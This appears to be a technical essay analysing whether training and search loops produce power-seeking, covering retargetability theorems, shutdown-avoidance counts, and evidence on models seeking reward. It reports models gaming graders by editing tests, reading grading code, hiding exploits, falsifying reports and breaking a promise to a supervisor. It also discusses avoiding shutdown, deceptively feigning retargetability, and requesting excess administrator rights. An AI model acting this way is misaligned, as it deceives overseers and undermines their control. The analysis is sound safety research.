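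In the search literature, Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed classes make up a negligible share of all classes. With four candidates and pass/fail scores, there are 16 evaluators, which form 65,535 non-empty classes. The evaluators fall into five orbits, according to how many candidates pass. A closed class must be a combination of whole orbits, so only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 classes are closed. With ten candidates, 2,047 of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ classes are closed.

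These figures describe a class picked at random, but people don't pick evaluators at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise that the closed classes might be the ones that matter in practice, so they also look at realistic restrictions. In most problems some candidates are neighbours, such as programs that differ by one line. If the scores of neighbours must differ by less than the largest difference between any two scores, the class isn't closed. It also isn't closed if the number of local minima, which are candidates that score lower than all their neighbours, is limited to less than the maximum possible.

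The scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the five answers of different lengths in 120 ways. If the scores of answers next to each other in length may differ by at most 1, only two of these remain, "longer is better" and "shorter is better", and both favour the smaller set.

In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) ran all 24 orders of checking four candidates on all 16 pass/fail functions and recorded how soon each order found the minimum. The results on this complete set agreed with the no-free-lunch theorem, but when Sroka built new test functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, some orders performed consistently better than others. The example is tiny, though simulations suggested that the effect persists in larger search spaces.

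A class that fails these tests for closure can still have an orbit tendency. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards based on four item weights are not closed under relabelling of the screens. Swapping the rewards of a key screen and a sword screen could give two screens with the same items different rewards. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not apply, and some ways of searching the screens may do better than others on average over these rewards. The proved ratio of 3 to 1 for leaving the first room still holds, because it needs only swaps of the weights, and every such swap gives another reward of the same form.

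## Loops that repeat: training and evolutionary search

The loops considered so far draw every candidate from a fixed generator. In reinforcement learning, the scores also change the generator. The algorithm lets a policy act, rewards its behaviour, and adjusts the policy to make rewarded behaviour more likely. After many rounds it returns a trained policy. We can treat a training run as a single decision procedure whose parameter is the reward function and whose outcome is the trained policy's behaviour. Whether this procedure is retargetable depends on how the trained policies change when a developer reassigns the rewards.

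### A criterion for training

Turner stated a criterion for this in a post that preceded the 2022 paper. Let f(X | u) be the probability that training with the reward function u produces a policy that ends in X. The probability covers everything random about the run, such as the network's initial weights. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, where the swap φᵢ turns A into the copy Bᵢ, and that the set of reward functions is closed under permutation. The criterion requires, for every reward function u in the set and every i,

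$$f(A\mid u)\;\le\; f(\varphi_i\cdot A\mid\varphi_i\cdot u).$$

If a developer moves the rewards from A to one of its copies, training must produce policies that reach the copy at least as often as they reached A before. One of Turner's examples is a simulated robot that earns a reward equal to its x-coordinate. If training reliably produces robots that move along the x-axis, rewarding the y-coordinate should produce robots that move along the y-axis just as reliably. The invariance condition for decision rules required the two probabilities to be equal, whereas this criterion also allows the copy to be easier to learn than A.

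Turner concludes that such a training process has an orbit tendency of strength n towards B. For n = 1 this follows from the same chain of inequalities as before. For larger n the criterion, as worded, is slightly too weak. Suppose A contains the outcome a, B contains b₁ and b₂, and a fourth outcome c lies outside both. Four distinct rewards have 24 arrangements, which split into two halves of 12 such that swapping any two rewards leads from one half to the other. Suppose training produces a with probability 0.4 and c with 0.6 in one half, and b₁ and b₂ with 0.4 each and c with 0.2 in the other. Swapping a's reward with that of b₁ or b₂ then turns a 0.4 chance of a into a 0.4 chance of that outcome, so the criterion holds for n = 2. But B is more likely than A in 12 arrangements and less likely in the other 12, so the tendency has only strength 1.

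The result holds if each swap φᵢ also never makes the other copies less likely. This condition is unnecessary if every run ends in A or B and the copies do not overlap. In that case, a reward function that favours A gives it a probability above one half. If two swaps led to the same reward function, two separate copies would each have a probability above one half, which is impossible.

Turner points out that the criterion is testable. Researchers cannot try every reward function, but they can train many policies in a simulated environment, swap the rewards, train again and compare how often the policies reach the rewarded outcomes. If training cannot easily be redirected toward reasonable objectives, then any shared tendency among the trained policies must come from something other than retargetability. Turner adds that a capable policy could pretend not to be retargetable so that its developers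 would be more likely to deploy it.

### Q-learning with three actions

For a very small problem, Turner calculated the probabilities exactly. An agent has three actions, Up, Right and Down, each leading to a different end state. One end state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for the actions, all starting at −100. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it tries one of the other two. It then replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received. After 100 steps, the trained policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

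Suppose the reward is on Down. The agent misses Down on its first, random choice with probability 2/3. On each of the remaining 99 steps it tries Down with probability ε/2, and once it has tried Down it will never prefer anything else. The probability of learning the best action is therefore

$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{99},$$

which is 0.996 for ε = 0.1. The other two actions share the remaining 0.4% equally. Moving the reward to another action moves these probabilities with it, so the criterion holds with equality. With A = {Down} and B = {Up, Right}, training is twofold retargetable towards B.

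The same formula gives the result for shorter runs with ε = 0.1:

| Steps | Probability of learning the best action | Reward functions favouring B / A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 3 / 0 |
| 6 | 0.484 | 3 / 0 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 2 / 1 |
| 20 | 0.748 | 2 / 1 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 2 / 1 |

In the shortest runs, the agent learns so little that Up and Right together remain more likely than Down even when the reward is on Down. With more training, a reward on Down makes Down more likely than the other two combined, so two of the three reward placements favor Up or Right and one favors Down.

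Turner then changes the example so that the symmetry fails. There are now a trillion actions, of which only two lead to the right-hand state, while half of the rest lead up and half lead down. With ε = 0.1, the agent makes only 10.9 random choices on average in 100 steps, so its chance of trying either of the two is roughly one in 46 billion. If the reward is on the right-hand state, the agent almost certainly never finds it and learns to go up or down at random. Down and Right are each a single outcome, so each is a copy of the other, but the agent is more likely to go down than right under all three reward functions, including the one that rewards only Right. With unlimited training, Q-learning would find the best action in any finite environment and the theorems for optimal policies would apply, but real training runs are finite.

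### Five arms and a ratio of four

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for a bandit problem with five actions, the counterpart of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with initially unknown rewards.) The agent trains for 100 trials, exploring with probability ε and otherwise taking the action that looks best. They show that it learns the best action with a probability of at least

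$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}.$$

The 4 appears because an exploring agent chooses among the four actions that it does not currently prefer. If the agent learns to take the first action, that action must have the highest reward, and swapping its reward with that of another action redirects training to the other action. Each swap makes a different action the best, so the four swaps produce four different reward functions. Training is therefore fourfold retargetable from the first action to the other four.

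The proof treats the probability of learning the best action as close to 1, but this probability depends on ε. The bound on it is 0.92 for ε = 0.1 but only 0.22 for ε = 0.01. The argument is secure when the bound exceeds one half, which requires ε above about 0.028. An agent that explores less may still be retargetable, but this proof does not show it.

### Stronger algorithms and Montezuma's Revenge

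In larger problems, whether a reward can redirect training depends on what the algorithm finds. Turner and Tadepalli's example is the earlier reward for Montezuma's Revenge, a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, does not explore well enough to leave the first room under any choice of weights. It never receives a reward from outside that room, so those rewards can't affect what it learns. Swapping the weights of the key and the sword therefore changes nothing, and the first clause of definition 3.5 fails.

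An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms would also find a sword. If it learned to stay in the first room because the key was worth more than the sword, swapping their weights would make it leave. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that remembers promising places and how to return to them, probably explores the whole level even when rewards are rare, so it can reach more final inventories and more changes to the weights redirect it.

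Turner and Tadepalli generalize from this contrast, claiming that better reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. A useful algorithm can train an agent for many tasks, which is close to what retargetability means. They gave the same explanation in 2022 for why training agents was not yet dangerous. The agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes.

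The steps of this argument have different standing:

| Step | Status in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|
| n-fold retargetability gives an orbit tendency of strength n | Proved |
| Training on the five-armed bandit is fourfold retargetable | Proved, given enough exploration |
| DQN cannot be redirected out of the first room, and Go-Explore probably can | Informal argument |
| More impressive algorithms are often more retargetable | Labelled as speculation |
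| Different rewards train different internal goals into an agent | Labelled as speculation |
| Training at scale produces power-seeking policies for most rewards | Prediction that depends on the speculation about internal goals |

They also expect that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a rule with an orbit tendency will have the tendency itself after some finite time. The conditions are needed because of ties. Suppose a procedure favours A by a margin that shrinks to zero, so that it approaches a rule that is indifferent between A and B. The indifferent rule satisfies the definition of an orbit tendency towards B, since it never favours A, but the procedure favours A at every finite time.

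### Reward as reinforcement

In 2022 Turner also argued that researchers, Turner included, had misunderstood reward and often spoke as if a trained agent would want it. In the algorithms that Turner considered, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, reward instead strengthens whatever computations came before it. For example, when a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network has been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. Even if the robot later understands that pressing a certain button delivers reward, its training has not strengthened a tendency to press the button for that purpose.

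Turner also answered the objection that training selects for agents with high reward. He argued that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet it did not produce creatures that care only about that. Critics replied that the argument covers a narrow class of agents that does not include language models. In 2025 Turner conceded part of this. He had not realised that a model pretrained on text can already reason about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen this reasoning.

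The training criterion still applies despite the argument, because f depends only on which policies training produces, not on their goals. But the argument weakens the reason to expect that the criterion holds. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes doesn't change which behaviours an untrained policy tries. If the robot never touches the button, moving the reward from the bin to the button won't train it to press the button.

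Turner therefore later judged that both power-seeking papers make the mistake about reward, the 2021 paper "super strongly" and the 2022 paper less strongly. Turner came to see the focus on optimal policies as misguided, and now thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with internal goals. Turner still considers retargetability the key mechanism and thinks the 2022 paper, unlike the earlier one, has some chance of applying to realistic training. On this reading, the parameter that matters is the goal an agent ends up with, so a theorem should count over such goals.

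### Counting goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made that change in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They keep the developer's reward function fixed and assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as another reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible. An agent that has learned the second goal ignores the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

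They then put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training, where it can shut down or carry on. No training state is reachable from there. The training data therefore don't constrain the rewards in this part of the environment, and reassigning those rewards always gives another compatible goal. This satisfies the second clause of definition 3.5, which human-written reward functions often fail to satisfy.

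For each state the agent can keep returning to, Krakovna and Kramar swap its reward with that of shutdown. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the 2021 theorem an agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever. If the discount rate is high enough, revisiting a state yields more total discounted reward than collecting its reward once. So if shutdown was optimal before a swap, its reward must have been higher than the other state's, and shutdown can't be optimal after the swap.

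Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent could stay in any of three states one step away. Staying in a state yields ten times its reward in total, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The rewards 10, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be assigned to shutdown and the three states in 24 ways. The agent chooses shutdown in the 6 arrangements where shutdown has the reward 10, because the best alternative is worth 9. It avoids shutdown in the other 18, which is exactly the guaranteed ratio of 3 to 1. With the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, since even when shutdown has the reward 10, staying in the state with reward 5 yields 50.

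The ratio grows with the number of states that qualify. A state qualifies if the agent can stay there and can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli's result requires training to respond when a developer changes the reward, and DQN shows that it may not. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this requirement, but they assume that the agent learns a goal, pursues it optimally in the new situation, and is equally likely to have learned any compatible goal. They list the last of these among their simplifying assumptions, and their result depends on it most.

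A network is unlikely to satisfy this condition. An agent that has learned to value coins will probably value them in new levels too, so its goal ties the rewards of new states to features it saw in training. If we swap the rewards of two new states, one with a coin and one without, the resulting goal still fits the training data, but training may never produce it. If the learned goals all come from a few features, we have to count over those features, as we did with the four item weights, and the ratio may be much smaller.

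### Changing what a language model believes its grader rewards

Experiments on language models can directly test one part of this, whether behaviour follows the reward when the reward changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining a large model under many reward functions would be expensive, so they instead changed what the model believed about its reward. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as blog posts and internal memos, in which the automatic grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leadership or its users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

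They first tested the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

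One test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the rewards for honesty and completion redirects the late checkpoint in the sense of definition 3.3, since it usually breaks its promise under one belief and keeps it under the other. The early checkpoint usually keeps its promise under both. Continued reinforcement learning therefore made the model easier to redirect, which fits the claim about better algorithms. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the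 model's preference for the grader over other authorities also rose during training. Its preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

The experiment is a limited test of the training criterion. It changes a trained model's belief about reward, whereas the criterion requires changing the reward and retraining. The result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. Each test compares only two behaviours, so it cannot show whether more reward functions lead training to a larger set of outcomes than to a smaller one.

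Whether training produces models that follow the grader seems to depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward and when it selects for habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking.

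A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that reasoning about reward starts out 100 times rarer than each habit that works on only one type of task, and that every 100 rounds of successful use double a strategy's weight. With a single type of task, both gain equally and the habit stays 100 times more common. With ten types, each with its own habit, reasoning about reward gains in every round, while each habit gains in only a tenth of them. Reasoning about reward therefore overtakes the habits after about 740 rounds. With two types, it takes about 1,330 rounds.

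Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasises the starting point instead. In its models, strategies that are already common at the start gain the most from training. This makes the criterion harder to meet, because swapping two rewards does not swap the starting probabilities of the behaviours that earn them.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

Selection can also change behaviour that the reward function ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If every copy of an answer inherits its traits unchanged, one round of selection changes the average of a trait z by

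$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where w is the weight that selection gives to an answer and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and selection gives polite answers a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8, because polite answers happen to be more accurate. The covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1, so the polite share rises from 50% to 60% although nobody rewarded politeness.

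The study trained a simple tabular policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and this quality was correlated with a trait that was not part of the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely. If none of the policy's actions showed the trait, its frequency could not change. The same holds for DQN, since training cannot strengthen the behaviour of leaving the first room if the policy never does it.

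A tendency to gain power could spread in this way if power helps with many of the rewarded tasks. There is little direct evidence from trained models. *What RLHF Actually Recruits*, a digest of recent research, summarises a benchmark in which ten frontier models could reach a goal either within the rules or by a shortcut that broke them. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of cases. Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro accounted for two thirds of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the permitted route was the most effective trigger. The benchmark did not vary the models' rewards, so it cannot test an orbit tendency. But all ten models faced tasks with the same options, so the number of options alone does not explain why some broke the rules and others did not.

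### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search, as in AlphaEvolve, leaves the language model unchanged and repeatedly selects among the programs it writes. Most new programs resemble the earlier ones they are based on, so the loop can find a very different program only through a series of intermediate ones, each of which has to score well enough to be kept.

Suppose five programs are numbered 1 to 5 in a row, and each differs from its neighbours by one edit. The loop starts with program 1. In each round it compares the current program with every program a mutation can reach and keeps the best. It stops when none of them scores higher. Set A contains programs 1 and 2, and set B contains programs 3, 4 and 5. The evaluator can rank the five programs in 120 ways.

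If each mutation makes one edit, the loop leaves program 1 only if program 2 scores higher, and it then reaches program 3 only if program 3 scores higher than program 2. The loop ends at program 1 for 60 evaluators, program 2 for 40, program 3 for 15, program 4 for four and program 5 for one.

| Largest mutation | Evaluators favouring B / A |
|---|---|
| One edit | 20 / 100 |
| Two edits | 50 / 70 |
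| Three edits | 66 / 54 |
| Four edits | 72 / 48 |

With mutations of four edits, the loop compares all five programs at once, and the odds favor the larger set three to two, as its size would suggest. With single edits, the odds favor the smaller set five to one, only because the search starts there. Swapping the scores of programs 1 and 3 can change which program scores highest, but it doesn't change which programs the search can reach with each edit.

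An evaluator might instead score programs by how close they are to a target position in the row, as when written answers are scored against a target length. The scores then rise steadily towards the best program, so even a search by single edits finds it. Leaving out ties, there are eight such rankings, and five favour B and three favour A whether the search is local or exhaustive. A local search can therefore respond well to the evaluators that people are likely to write and badly to most members of an orbit.

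Gradual scores also let a repeated loop reach programs that a single round would almost never produce. Suppose a program needs six changes in order, and each mutation has a 1/10 chance of making the next one. If every change raises the score, the loop needs about ten attempts per change, or 60 in all. If the evaluator rewards only the finished program, and one attempt has to make all six changes, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the loop needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. How far an evaluator can steer the loop therefore depends on the scores it gives to intermediate programs, but the theorem counts only final outcomes.

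### When the loop finds a flaw in its evaluator

A loop that can reach distant programs can also reach ones that score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators, for example when an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points. An evaluator that checked whether cos²(100πx) − 1/2 is positive at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 would find the value 1/2 every time, although the function is negative on half of the interval.

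Coding agents provide more cases. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test by the evaluation group METR, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR found more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests, the two o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples on some tasks. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, they reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%.

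An evaluator that runs tests gives the same score to an honest solution and a successful trick, such as rewriting the tests. As with any tie, the chance of selecting each one then depends on how often the generator produces it. Suppose that on a hard task, one attempt in 10,000 solves the problem and one in 100 rewrites the tests. Then about 99% of the passing attempts are tricks, and a training loop mostly reinforces those.

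Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models in this way, rewarding them for code that passed unit tests without checking how they had written it. Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of both models from before and after this training, using the choice between two ways of building lists in Python. Reversing the grader's supposed preference changed how often gpt-oss-120b followed it by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, the average change rose from 2 to 15 points. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader as well as how to edit the tests. Redwood's researchers had noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5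 did.

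## What a selection loop would inherit

When training rewards a model for rewriting its tests, the model does the rewriting, and the training loop only compares scores and adjusts the model. The statement that selection loops tend towards power is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to what a loop selects or to the loop. It covers three separate claims:

- The plan that a loop selects passes through states with many options.
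- The policy that a loop selects seeks power once someone deploys it.
- The loop itself acts to gain resources or to keep running.

The orbit theorem can support the claim about plans. It supports the claim about policies only if the candidates are policies and the outcomes are what those policies do in the world. It doesn't apply to the claim about the loop.

### Selected plans

The loop that scores random joystick sequences in Pac-Man selects a plan. The claim about plans follows if the loop's sample includes every ending, because the winning sequence then goes right under four of the six reward functions, and going right leads to the state with more options.

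The same count applies to more practical plans. Suppose a loop compares written plans for a job on a company's servers, and the evaluator scores the final state each plan would leave them in. One final state is possible with ordinary permissions, and four others require administrator rights. If the loop compares plans for all five states and their scores all differ, four fifths of the evaluators in each orbit select a plan that asks for administrator rights, which allow far more than the plan requires.

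The plan is a fixed list of steps, so it does not use those extra options. If the company refuses the request, the later steps fail, and the list contains no other way to get the rights. The risk depends on who carries out the plan. A person might remove the request or give up the rights afterwards. An automated agent would also hold the rights, and what it did with them would depend on the agent, not on the loop that selected the plan.

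### Selected policies

A policy has an action for every state, so it can react to a refusal. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as "a property of the policy training process" and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. The theorem's probabilities, like those in the training criterion, are averages over all the policies that training might produce. They concern the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that these policies follow from a given starting state.

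In the power-seeking theorems, a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states from which an agent could do well on average over many reward functions. This concerns only where the policy goes, so the policy need not represent power in any way. A policy whose only behaviour is to move right at the Pac-Man fork meets the definition. It also does not require the policy to try another route when the first is blocked, as someone who seeks a thing in the everyday sense would.

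The claim about deployed policies therefore has two conditions. First, the candidates must be policies, which excludes best-of-k over written answers but includes a developer who trains 20 policies and deploys the one that scores best. Second, the outcomes must be what the policies do in the world. The second condition is harder to meet because developers mostly score behaviour in tests.

Suppose trained policies solve the test tasks by one of two methods, and one in ten of the policies using each method will resist when an operator tries to switch it off. No test includes such an operator. An evaluator selects a resisting policy 10% of the time, whichever method it scores higher. Swapping the two scores changes the method selected but not the rate of resistance, so the evaluator cannot redirect the loop from policies that accept shutdown to policies that resist it. If resistance were more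 common among policies that use the first method, an evaluator that scored this method higher would select resisting policies more often, as with politeness and accuracy in the earlier example. But that effect comes from a correlation in the generator and would occur regardless of how many outcomes each kind of policy could reach.

The starting state also matters. A majority among trajectories from the start of a game may not hold among trajectories from other states, where deployment usually begins. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* attaches a further condition to its prediction about trained policies, which holds only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

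### The loop itself

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides what people call optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try any candidate, get its score and then try another. A candidate's quality does not depend on what the process tried before, and only the final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and checks the result. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each of its decisions affects both the result and what remains possible afterwards.

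Keeping options open is useful to a controller because it cannot undo its actions. Once a ghost has caught Pac-Man, the cherry is out of reach for good. A loop that scores joystick sequences can score one that ends at the ghost and still score one that ends at the cherry afterward, because a bad candidate uses up only one evaluation.

The menu of a selection loop also leaves out choices about how the loop itself runs. In best-of-16, the menu contains possible answers but not "draw a seventeenth answer" or "rent another computer", so no evaluator scores those options. Relabelling the scores can change which answer the loop returns, but the loop still stops after 16 draws because the developer set that number.

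A loop can run for a long time without acting to prolong its run. Suppose the generator proposes a with probability 0.98 and b₁ and b₂ with probability 0.01 each, and the loop draws until it finds the outcome with the highest score. It takes about one draw on average under the two evaluators that rank a first, and 100 under the other four. Most evaluators in the orbit therefore produce long runs, but if an operator stops the program after 30 draws, nothing in it detects or resists this. Whether most evaluators produce long runs also depends on the generator. If it proposed a with probability 0.01 and b₁ and b₂ with probability 0.495 each, the loop would take about two draws on average under the same four evaluators and 100 under the two that rank a first.

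Demski acknowledges that the line between selection and control is blurry. Engineers often use a search to design a controller, as when training produces a policy, and a controller can also contain a search. A chess program evaluates many moves, which is selection, but it plays only one, and that move changes the rest of the game. Similarly, when a language-model agent uses best-of-k to choose each action, each call to the loop is selection, but the agent as a whole follows one path and can lose options permanently. The claim about policies may then apply to the agent, even though each call stops after k draws.

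A search that decides how to spend its own effort is partly a controller. When evaluations take a lot of compute, a wasted one uses up budget that the search cannot recover. Suppose the developer also lets the search spend part of its budget on requesting more computing time, and the search chooses such actions by their expected effect on the final score. It can then try to extend its own run to reach candidates that it could not reach otherwise. The counting argument could apply to such a system, but only because the developer added that action. An ordinary evolutionary loop might come closer to this by accident if a candidate program, while the evaluator was running it, altered the code that limits its running time. The program would then be acting on the loop, as it does when it edits its tests.

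### Traders who bid at random

An orbit tendency can arise even when no part of a system seeks power. An experiment in economics is a useful model. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published a comparison of markets of human traders with markets of programs that chose their prices at random. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that it grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. The students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one by their teacher, so Gode and Sunder wrote a one-line strategy. When a market of 12 copies worked almost as well as a market of people, they spent months looking for a bug that would explain it.

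*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's design. There were six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller a private cost for every unit it could sell. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price met or crossed, a trade took place at whichever price had been posted first, and the market then cancelled all other bids and asking prices. The computer picked the random traders one at a time to post prices. Gode and Sunder used five patterns of supply and demand.

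Unconstrained random traders could name any price up to 200. Constrained ones drew only prices that could not cause a loss, so a buyer bid between 0 and its own value, and a seller asked between its own cost and 200. Gode and Sunder described this limit as a budget constraint that the market imposed. Neither type remembered earlier prices or learned from them. The random traders had 30 seconds per trading period, and the human traders, who were business students, had four minutes.

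The main measure was allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Tubaro (2009) gives an example in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* with five buyers who value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and five sellers with costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is 15, which requires the three buyers with the highest values to buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs. If each buyer instead trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5, an efficiency of 33%. Avoiding losses is therefore not enough to make a market efficient.

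A handbook chapter by Duffy reports the averages:

| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, any price | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses | 98.7% |
| Human | 97.6% |

The constrained traders did slightly better than the people. Tubaro explains that a buyer with a high value draws bids from a wider range and so tends to bid more, and the auction gives priority to the highest bid. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs therefore tend to trade first, although no trader aims for this.

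Economists disagree about how much the traders contribute to the market's efficiency. Gode and Sunder attributed it mainly to the rules of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose the supposed budget constraint. Its organisers do not know what a good is worth to each buyer, and they have no reason to turn away a buyer who brings more money than the good is worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat see the constraint as a rule the traders follow, that they never accept a trade that makes them worse off. They also deny that prices settled. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. Tubaro similarly places the traders between optimisation and a complete lack of intelligence.

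The market's rules still matter. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* studies a market without the rule that cancels all bids and asks after a trade and makes every trader draw new ones. Avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency. The random traders do avoid losses, but they don't try to trade, to profit or to improve their position in the market.

### One seller and three buyers

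A market with a single good for sale can be treated as a selection loop. The possible buyers are the outcomes, and the values they place on the good are the evaluator. Suppose buyers 1, 2 and 3 value the good at 10, 5 and 0. In each round, the seller asks for a random price between 0 and 10, and a randomly chosen buyer bids a random amount between 0 and that buyer's value. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade. Otherwise another round begins with new draws.

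The chance that a bid is high enough is the average bid divided by 10. This is 5/10 = 1/2 for buyer 1, 2.5/10 = 1/4 for buyer 2 and 0 for buyer 3. Since each buyer is equally likely to be picked, buyer 1 gets the good with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/4}=\frac{2}{3},$$

and buyer 2 gets it with probability 1/3.

Now let A contain buyer 1 and let B contain buyers 2 and 3. The three values can be assigned to the buyers in six ways:

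| Value of buyer 1 | Assignments | Buyer 1 gets the good | Buyer 2 or 3 gets it | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | B |

Buyers 2 and 3 together are more likely to get the good than buyer 1 in four of the six assignments, which is the theorem's ratio of two to one. The proof applies because the market treats all buyers alike, in the sense that two buyers who swap values also swap their chances of getting the good.

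The exact probabilities depend on the rules of the market, but the vote depends on them less. If all three buyers bid in every round and the highest bid wins whenever it meets the asking price, the buyer with value 10 gets the good 85% of the time. If the seller's first asking price stands until somebody meets it, that buyer gets the good 82% of the time. The vote is four to two in both cases.

The tendency also doesn't depend on whether the no-loss rule counts as intelligence. If every buyer bids between 0 and 10 regardless of what the good is worth to them, each gets it a third of the time, and buyers 2 and 3 together are favoured in all six assignments.

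Treating the buyers unequally can reverse the vote. If only buyer 1 may bid in the first three rounds, buyer 1 gets the good 72% of the time even with a value of 5, so four of the six assignments favour the smaller set. This advantage works like bias in a generator.

In the symmetric market, the larger set has its majority even though no buyer has more options than another. Buyers 2 and 3 form a set only because we grouped them. They do not cooperate, and neither gains control over anything by being in the set. The market has the orbit tendency that the theorem describes, but nothing in it corresponds to power.

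### From a larger set to power

In Pac-Man, the larger set is linked to power because the maze lets Pac-Man reach the cherry and the apple only by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli rely on this link when they explain their title. They call heading for the larger set power-seeking because a dead Pac-Man can do nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* makes the corresponding assumption about the real world, that an agent can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. The theorem about retargetable procedures includes no such premise about the environment, so each application must add the premise that the outcomes in the larger set can be reached only through control or survival.

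In the server example, if a slower method could produce each of the four other final conditions with ordinary permissions, a plan that asks for administrator rights would tie with a plan that doesn't, because the evaluator scores only the final condition. Which of them the loop selected would depend on how often the generator proposed each.

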